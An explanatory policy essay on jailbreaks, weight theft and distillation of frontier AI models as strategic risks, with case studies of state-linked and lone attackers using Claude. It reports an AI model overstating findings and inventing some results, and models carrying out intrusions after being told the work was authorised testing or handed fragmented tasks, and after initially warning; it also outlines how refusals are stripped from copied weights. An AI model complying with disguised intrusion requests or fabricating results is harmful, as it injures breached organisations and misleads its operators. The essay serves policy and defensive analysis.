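# Jailbreaking and theft of deployed AI models as strategic vulnerabilities for governments

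## What jailbreaks and model theft are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. Model theft means obtaining the model itself, or a working imitation of it, without the maker's consent. Both matter most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies run as public services. Governments now treat both as security problems because a model that can find software flaws for a bank can also find them for a hostile intelligence service.

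### Weights and the service built on them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Each weight is the strength of a connection in an artificial neural network, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on. During training, a program feeds data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Producing the weights of a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

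Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without its maker. The American research organisation RAND (2024) found that a thief would need only two other things, computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network). RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

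Ordinary customers have no access to the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. The request goes to a data centre, where specialised chips hold a copy of the weights, run the text through the network and produce the answer token by token. The company's servers then send back only the text. The company can add a check at every step because it owns or rents the machines involved.

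The public interface is the most exposed part, and it has to be: a company that sells answers must take questions from strangers. Behind it are the servers, and not all copies of the weights are necessarily on them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that some AI companies' researchers still kept weights on their own machines, laptops included, though the practice would probably shrink. Then there are the people with access, both employees and the suppliers whose equipment and code the company depends on. RAND counted 38 routes to the weights, which run from unpatched software through bribery and planted job candidates to an armed break-in. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the more exotic routes, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. (RAND also graded protection in five security levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5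 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.)

Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender a little, because copying them out takes enough time and bandwidth that a watchful company can notice. An engineer can memorize the architecture, however, and take it without copying any files.

### Safeguards and what a jailbreak does to them

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. No single one is reliable, so developers stack them.

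Developers start with refusal training before release, training the model further on human judgements of its answers so that it learns to decline dangerous requests. They also attack the model themselves and train it against the prompts that worked. But they need an example of a failure before they can train it away, so attackers can look for failures the developers haven't found.

*Classifiers* are smaller AI systems that read the request and the answer and block exchanges that look dangerous. They add to the cost of running a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version built at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, which added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that adds much less. A classifier that needs little computing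 screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that needs more. A classifier strict enough to catch nearly every dangerous request will also block harmless ones from honest users. Anthropic calls this deliberate over-blocking a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company widened that margin for its model Claude Fable 5.

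Access limits determine who may use a model. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It also released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

Finally, software and human reviewers search past use for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and the company closes the accounts responsible. Anthropic lists other such measures, including a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report weaknesses) and a rapid-response process.

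Refusal training is the only one of these layers built into the model's weights. The maker runs the classifiers, account checks and logs separately, and much of the difference between a jailbreak and a theft follows from that separation.

A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker words a request so that the model does not refuse it and, where there are classifiers, disguises the request or the answer so that they miss it too. The account checks stay in place, and the exchange still passes through the company's systems. Disguise also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one style of jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore end up with a noticeably worse model than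 ordinary customers have. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect as much.

A jailbreak's seriousness depends heavily on how much it unlocks. In Anthropic's terms, a *minor* jailbreak gets a request past classifiers that would have blocked it only out of caution, such as routine defensive work that resembles an attack. A *narrow* harmful jailbreak produces one dangerous behaviour and little else. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

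Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because manufacturing an illegal substance at scale takes many exchanges with a model, and someone who needs a new trick for every question will struggle to finish. Cunningham and colleagues call a technique universal if it consistently works on most of the test questions in one domain, in their case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique that meets this definition might still be useless for a cyberattack.

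It is still unclear whether a determined attacker can always find one. Red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission) spent over 1,700 hours on the newest system in that study, and none found a technique that drew highly detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the attack has become difficult, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. An earlier version had also withstood the testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, yet specialists outside the programme broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

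### Three ways to lose control of a model

An attacker can put a model to uses its maker forbids in three ways. The first is to use prompts to get past the model's restrictions on the maker's own service. The second is to copy the model's weights. The third is *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities.

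Distillation is a normal technique that companies use to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Bengio and colleagues mention a student model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune this way, not counting its earlier training. Developers object when a competitor collects their models' answers in bulk, through false accounts and against the terms of service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

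| | Misuse through the maker's service | Copied weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds afterwards | Answers, plus a technique that works until the maker blocks it | The complete model | A different model with some of the original's abilities |
| Whether safeguards still apply | Yes, except those the attacker has got round | Only refusal training, which the holder can remove | They apply to the teacher's answers; the student's owner decides what the student refuses |
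| Whether the maker can see it | Often, in its own records | Perhaps the theft, but not the later use | The questions, if it spots the pattern, but not the later use |
| Whether the maker can undo it | It can patch the technique and close the account | No | It can close accounts but cannot recall the student |

Misuse is the easiest of these to repair, since a hosted model has one owner who can change it for everybody at once. When researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But a patch can't undo what attackers have already done with the model's answers, such as breaking into a ministry and stealing its files.

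Someone who copies a model's weights escapes the safeguards on the maker's servers, leaving only the model's refusal training. Evidence from *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download, fairly consistently suggests that this training would not last long. Attackers can remove refusals with a small amount of further training or a single targeted edit, according to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), because the dangerous abilities remain in the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few dozen steps of hostile training have consistently undone the best methods for resisting such tampering, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a case in which ten examples, unrelated to the dangerous subject, were enough. A thief can alter stolen weights just as a legal user can alter downloaded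 ones, so there is little reason to expect a closed model's refusals to hold up better.

One possible defence is to delete the dangerous knowledge, so that removing a model's refusals uncovers nothing. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested this using harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as factual recall and running code. None of the methods tested met all three requirements: working on a finished model, surviving tampering and leaving neighbouring skills intact. Keeping the material out of the training data looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues judge that such filtering can make a model more resistant to harmful tampering, at least for broad fields of knowledge. They also note OpenAI's report that its open-weight models stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability even after deliberately hostile retraining.

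That remedy suits a model that the maker intends to publish, but it is a poor fit for a closed model whose maker wants some customers to have the ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example. They share an underlying model, so a thief who took the weights behind the guarded version would also have the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

No one can recall a stolen copy either. Hosting sites can take down a leaked model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but a takedown would not affect a copy on an intelligence service's own computers. The developer might not know that copy exists, since most advanced intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND.

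Distillation gives the attacker less than a copy of the model would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign firms could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way and instead sold similar ones more cheaply (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). A distilled model does not inherit the original's classifiers or account checks, and it learns refusals only if its new owner trains it on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it unlikely that illicitly distilled models keep the original's protections. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the way distillation works makes the claim plausible.

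One request for a careful data analysis looks like any other, so a model's maker has reason to suspect distillation only when variations of the request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Intermediaries make even that pattern harder to detect. Anthropic found resellers that mixed distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers and replaced each banned account with a new one. A maker that catches a campaign early can limit what the student model learns, but it cannot take back the answers already collected.

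### Commercial and strategic losses

A loss is *commercial* when it falls on the company, through lost sales or research that a rival no longer has to pay for. It is *strategic* when it changes what states or armed groups can do to one another. RAND makes much the same distinction between the business motive for guarding weights, which has always existed, and a newer motive, the security of the wider public.

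Copying a model can cause a commercial loss or a strategic one, depending on how the copy is used. A firm that distils a coding assistant and undercuts the original only costs the maker money. If an army uses the distilled model to break into foreign networks, the loss is also strategic. Jailbreaks tend to do more strategic than commercial harm, since the attacker's target can lose a great deal while the company may lose almost nothing.

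The strategic importance of a jailbreak or theft depends on *uplift*, meaning what the model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A jailbreak that produces only what any free model would also produce doesn't change anything between states, even if it embarrasses the company. Neither does the theft of a model that is no better than those the thief could have downloaded.

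Official statements do not always distinguish commercial losses from strategic ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) describes distillation as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". Leadership could mean market share, or it could mean an advantage in intelligence and war. Evidence that a Chinese company saved on training costs would establish a commercial loss, but showing a strategic loss would also require knowing what the copied abilities allow the Chinese state to do that it could not do before.

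## Why the loss of a model is treated as a loss to the state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the fullest argument that losing control of a model harms a whole country. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI developers. The paper compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and takes many of its remedies from the controls that keep such weapons away from terrorists.

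### From weapons material to model weights

No higher authority protects states, so each watches its strength relative to its rivals, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to shift that balance. Many capable AI agents together can do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country's economic strength would depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it. In war, AI might produce what they call a superweapon. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's infrastructure would give its owner a sweeping advantage but leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. A system that found every hidden missile submarine might undo the deterrent too. Its owner could then hold a *strategic monopoly*, with every other state subject to its will.

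The next premise is that AI could help terrorists do far more harm. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group with an AI guide could do far worse with an engineered pathogen. They also argue that only a state or highly skilled operatives could have built Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but that AI could put such sabotage within reach of much smaller groups.

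Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders in these two fields, which is largely why losing a model matters. A pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power and water systems run old software that operators can't easily switch off to repair, so known flaws go unfixed for years. The researchers grant that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

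Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, just as nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a bioweapon. Threats can restrain a state. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage any government's attempt to gain dominance through AI, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorists are less predictable, so on this argument the only reliable course is to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands.

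Hendrycks and colleagues derive three controls from these premises. Governments should track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Developers should guard weights as states guard weapons designs, with vetted staff and restricted access. Public models should have safeguards comparable to the screening at DNA synthesis companies, which refuse orders for known pathogens. On this view, jailbreaks and thefts are both failures of nonproliferation.

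The comparison works best for chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count. It is weaker for safeguards, which evidently make attacks harder but don't keep a determined team out. Hendrycks and colleagues called safeguards fairly robust, citing systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded, but Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it tried.

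Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower "implausible" and do not ask companies to make their model weights safe from China. Such security would take years to achieve and would drive abroad the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They recommend defending instead against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who would publish the weights on principle. They also list weight theft among the covert measures that states might use to restrain one another.

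### The same argument aimed at China

Other writers also compare AI models to weapons but worry about theft by a rival state. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, likens the leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. Arnold, a political scientist, fears that China could reach human-level general AI first, perhaps through espionage, and gain a strategic monopoly. He would leave low-risk models unregulated but put the most dangerous ones under something close to military rules, with audited data centres, security clearances, and a classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

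Arnold therefore demands the protection that Hendrycks and colleagues consider self-defeating. They disagree mainly about what happens after one country pulls ahead. Protecting a lead in AI is worth losing some foreign researchers if that lead decides which country dominates the century, but the protection adds little security if rivals can sabotage the leader's data centres anyway.

In The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney focus on unreleased models, which companies test and use for their own research before selling them. A spy who copied one would get abilities ahead of anything on the market, and American officials might learn what the model could do only after the theft.

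*America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, bases its argument on past industrial espionage. Chinese hackers took patents and know-how from the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel in 2004. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and the Chinese firm Huawei moved into its market. A Chinese customer stole control software from the wind-turbine company American Superconductor, costing it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. The essay recommends that Washington declare large-scale theft of AI secrets a "strategic attack" and respond with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, disruption of the attacker's infrastructure.

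Each of those precedents was first a commercial loss, and theft may not have been what sank Nortel, which had also been through an accounting scandal. The essay's argument is that the theft of enough industries eventually shifts national power. That may well be true over thirty years of espionage, but it doesn't follow that the theft of any particular model will have that effect.

### Four losses under one word

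When these writers call a loss strategic, they may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: a rival state gains military or intelligence ability, the country that made the model loses a lead it paid for, terrorists or criminals gain abilities that only states had, or governments that depend on the model lose a service they need.

Covino and Delaney point out that the Chinese military already uses American models that anyone can download, and they expect it to use stolen ones too, for instance to find *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen weights for its own purposes. Both are forecasts, though fairly safe ones. It is unclear how much a stolen model would add to what Chinese models already do.

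A state can lose its lead when a model is stolen, because the thief needs neither the money nor the chips to train it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow its AI development. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, on hardware that those restrictions are meant to keep from adversaries. Covino and Delaney add that a Chinese developer could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones.

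How much it matters to lose a lead in AI depends on whether the lead brings a lasting advantage. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. If there is no finish line, and countries benefit from AI mainly by using it widely over decades, then losing a lead of a few months is only a setback.

### Mythos and the classified systems

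The claim that AI gives small groups the powers of a state was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when an American senator appeared to give an example. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026) on 11 June, Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. His stated source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

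Warner was relaying a conversation. Rudd was not one of the hearing's four witnesses, and the NSA later declined to comment. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner raised the conversation as part of an argument for compulsory tests of frontier models before release.

A more modest account came twelve days later in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Finding a mistake in software is considerably different from exploiting it, because an intruder still has to turn the mistake into a working attack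 and get past any other defences.

Shashank Joshi, whose Economist article had spread Warner's words, wrote that taking them literally would be a mistake. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) adds that Mythos has needed an expert's guidance to find critical flaws, and quotes a specialist who points out that classified networks expose very little to attack. Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

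Even on the cautious reading, testers using Mythos found real weaknesses in some of the country's best-protected systems within hours. But these testers had permission, expert knowledge and help from the model's maker. A foreign intelligence service also has experts and may find its own way onto the network, so the episode is fair evidence that a rival state would gain from Mythos. It provides little evidence of what terrorists would gain. Testing that would require giving the model to people without training and measuring what they managed to break into.

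Groups with some skill of their own fall in between. *America's Endangered AI* cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that more than 60 Iran-aligned cyber groups mobilised in early 2026, many of them using AI tools. For such groups, a better model could plausibly make up for a shortage of experts.

### Governments as customers

A state can also lose a model when the service stops. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes armed forces building AI into logistics, intelligence analysis and command support faster than anyone is securing it. An enemy may only need to slow such a system down or manipulate its answers, not steal or destroy it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armies to become more dependent on AI, because an army that gave it up would be outmatched by one that kept it.

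The clearest case so far resulted from a US government order, not an enemy attack. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. IANS Research reports that the NSA itself lost access to Mythos. Allies lost access too. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that they included the UK AI Security Institute, which was in the middle of evaluating the models.

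In this case, a measure meant to keep the models from adversaries cut off the government's own analysts and an allied testing body. Anyone weighing a restriction on strategic grounds has to consider that loss too, and it grows as more agencies come to rely on commercial models.

### How long a stolen model keeps its value

Open-weight models are the main difficulty for the argument that losing a model is a loss to the state, because if a free model will match the stolen one within months, the theft gives the thief only a few months' advantage.

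Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 the closest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its index of general ability from January to May 2026.

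The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and found it four to seven months behind. The institute's earlier evaluations had shown a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the figure Epoch AI published in October for the newer GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months. Tests that developers know less well may show longer lags. FutureSearch cites an American government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

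The value of a theft depends on how long it gives the thief an advantage over anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Let *g* be the number of months between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight equal. If a thief copies the weights *t* months after the frontier model's release and needs *s* months to get them running, the advantage lasts *g − t − s* months. For a theft before release, *t* is negative, so the advantage lasts longer. The table's one-month setup time and theft dates are illustrative.

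| Estimate of the gap | Gap in months | Advantage if stolen at release | If stolen three months later | If stolen three months before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | about 3 | about 2 | none | about 5 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 3 | none | 6 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 9 |

On the general measures, a stolen model may offer little advantage over a free one after three months. China may gain even less from theft, because Chinese companies develop both Kimi and GLM and may have better models that they have not yet released.

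One good reply, however, is that months of lag are a poor measure of the gap in ability when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in hacking since its testing began. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of equal ability would arrive between August and November. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April could have used the intervening months to find flaws that owners of older models could not. A spy who gets into a ministry's network during that time may still be there after everyone else has caught up.

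Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos so that they can repair important software before attackers have a model as good. If attackers stole Mythos early, they could use it before the repairs were finished, so even a four-month head start could matter a great deal to defenders.

The table's last column supports Covino and Delaney's concern about unreleased models. AI Frontiers likewise argues that an adversary that wants to lead, rather than follow closely, has to steal models before their public release. It is hard for outsiders to know how far ahead those models are. Stolen models that speed up AI research could also help the thief build the next generation, so the advantage might last longer than it otherwise would.

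The gap may be small partly because of copying. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If that has helped the makers of open-weight models keep up, today's gap understates the lead American developers would have without copying, and citing the gap as proof that copying does little harm would be circular.

These replies are more convincing about rival states than about terrorists. A terrorist group can wait until the weights of a comparable model are published and then remove its refusals, so protecting closed weights only delays the group. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Their position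 is consistent, but the ban would have to bind Chinese developers, who would be giving up their strongest means of competing with American ones.

### Chips after the theft

A shortage of chips would do little to stop espionage with a stolen model. The model still needs computers to run on, but RAND estimates that this costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion. A billion tokens is a lot of text for a small team searching for software flaws, and an intelligence service could easily afford it.

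A shortage of chips would greatly limit the economic use of a stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues tie national power both to how capable a country's AI is and to how many chips it has to run it. Stealing a model's weights gives a country more capable AI but no more chips. A country short of chips could not use the model across its whole economy or run the thousands of copies that automated AI research might require. American export controls on chips would therefore keep much of their effect after a theft. Distilling the model into smaller ones would let the country run more copies on the same chips, but those copies would be somewhat less capable.

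### Secrecy and commercial interest

Treating models as state secrets would also shut out people who make them safer. In their letter on Mythos, experts called it dangerous to take the best defensive tools away "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing. They also argued that Mythos was not unique, but that point also weakens their objection, because defenders could partly make do with other models, as many of the signatories already did. The UK AI Security Institute could not replace its access so easily, since its job was to test those particular models.

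Secrecy might not work. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a rival could detect a very large AI project from its energy use and the movements of well-known researchers, and notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked critical information. After Anthropic restored access to its models on 30 June 2026, a contributor to War on the Rocks called for "more bridges — not higher walls" between the government and AI companies.

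Much of this objection no longer applies if a company guards the weights and leaves the research open. *America's Endangered AI* reports that Anthropic requires several authorised employees, each with a separate key, to approve access to its most sensitive weights. That control doesn't stop outside researchers from testing the model through the ordinary service. Arnold's proposal is harder to defend against the objection because it would classify methods as well as models. A rival may well learn that a project exists and still be unable to steal several terabytes of weights.

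The companies have an obvious financial interest in this view. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that capable open models at a fraction of the price would ruin the leading laboratories' profit margins. Covino and Delaney include damage to American companies' market position among the harms of theft. Arnold openly presents security spending as a government co-investment that would strengthen the leading laboratories financially. A policy that kept cheap Chinese models out of the American market would raise those companies' profits whether or not it made anyone safer.

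But the strategic argument also supports measures that burden the companies. *America's Endangered AI* calls for binding minimum controls on how they store weights and which employees can access them. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model maliciously to cause major harm. In June 2026, the same reasoning kept Anthropic from selling its newest models for more than two weeks, despite its objections. The companies' self-interest is a better reason to distrust calls for protection from competitors than calls for tighter weight security, which they would have to pay for at least in part.

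## Espionage carried out with a jailbroken Claude, 2025

A foreign intelligence service can use a model without stealing it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to break into organisations' networks. Two months later the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

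The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. It believed this was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to such targets for intelligence collection.

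### How the operation worked

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. It divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, collected the results and moved the operation to its next stage. The copies mostly used free tools that are also popular with *penetration testers*, whom organisations hire to try to break into their systems. The attackers wrote little malware, and most of their programming connected Claude to existing tools.

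| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and gave Claude a false account of the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the actual break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of those details on sensitive systems |
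| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to copy out |
| Keeping records | Logged systems, login details and progress | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the review took five to twenty minutes. Even if every hour of Claude's work took ten minutes to review, one operator could run six intrusions at once.

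Claude therefore mostly saved the attackers labour. The 80 to 90% figure measures its share of the work, not how much of the skill it supplied. People built the framework, chose the targets and made the most important decisions. Less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale, as Anthropic concluded, but this campaign is weak evidence for that because Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

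Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported login details that didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important turned out to be public information. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How the attackers got past the safeguards

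The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. The framework made this story more plausible by giving Claude individual tasks that looked routine, without the context of the larger operation.

Penetration testers and intruders do much the same things, but testers have the network owner's permission. A model cannot verify that permission from inside a conversation, so refusal training handles these requests badly. A model that refused them all would be useless to the people defending networks, and Anthropic justifies releasing capable models partly by arguing that defenders need them. The attackers' false claim to be testers also seems to have covered everything from reconnaissance to data theft, so in practice it worked much like a universal jailbreak.

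Claude's refusal training had not stopped the attack, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected it. Anthropic said that the attack's persistence triggered detection. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

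It is hard to judge how much damage this prevented. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. If the group did pass its access to other teams, closing its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

### What outsiders could check

Critics objected that Anthropic had given outsiders too little to check, and the objection is largely fair. The company did not name any victims or explain why it attributed the campaign to China. It also did not publish technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations could have searched for in their own records. The FBI's warning of December 2026 about AI-enabled attacks lists about a hundred such addresses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI for defence, which its account ends by urging security teams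 to experiment with.

The closest Anthropic came to an answer was to say that it had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. They needed the information most, and victims of espionage seldom want publicity. The account is also a poor advertisement for Anthropic, since it describes the company's own product breaking into government agencies and inventing some of its results. But outsiders still cannot confirm the 80 to 90% figure or the link to the Chinese state. Both rest on Anthropic's word, although later investigations by other companies have made the general method much more believable.

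### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that an unknown person had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a huge theft of tax and voter information. The attacker used Claude to find weaknesses, write code to exploit them and automate the theft.

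Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an account in which Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

Gambit published its full technical report in April, after a delay that gave the affected agencies time to respond. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises the report's finding that one attacker breached nine government organisations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, involving hundreds of millions of citizen records. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a ban by Anthropic alone would not necessarily have ended the campaign.

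Some of the supposed victims disputed the first report. According to Dataconomy, the state government of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, and the national electoral institute denied any unauthorised access. Anthropic's bans are good evidence that someone misused Claude in this way, but claims about the scale of the theft rely much more on Gambit's analysis.

If Gambit is right, the case supports the worry about small groups better than GTG-1002 does, because a single person carried out an attack on a national government that might once have taken a team. Claude's contribution is less clear. Gambit found at least 20 weaknesses in the government's systems, and a capable hacker might have exploited some of them without AI, though probably more slowly.

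### Whether attackers still need a jailbreak

The false claim of authorised testing still worked in the summer of 2026. The American security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August and had left their own servers publicly accessible. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, reports that all four got round the models' safeguards, often by making this claim. Their victims included healthcare organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. Anthropic had still not closed this route after GTG-1002 in the versions of Claude that these groups used.

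The four groups mostly used Claude, although they also had DeepSeek's open-weight models. They evidently thought the better model was worth the effort of jailbreaking.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that take a goal, break it into steps, run the necessary tools and use the results to choose each next step. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download one. The NCSC said that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide access to commercial models without the maker's permission.

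Open-weight models have safeguards too, but these rarely slow a determined user. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui, who called the safeguards on the older models "easy to overcome". An attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session and try again. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness.

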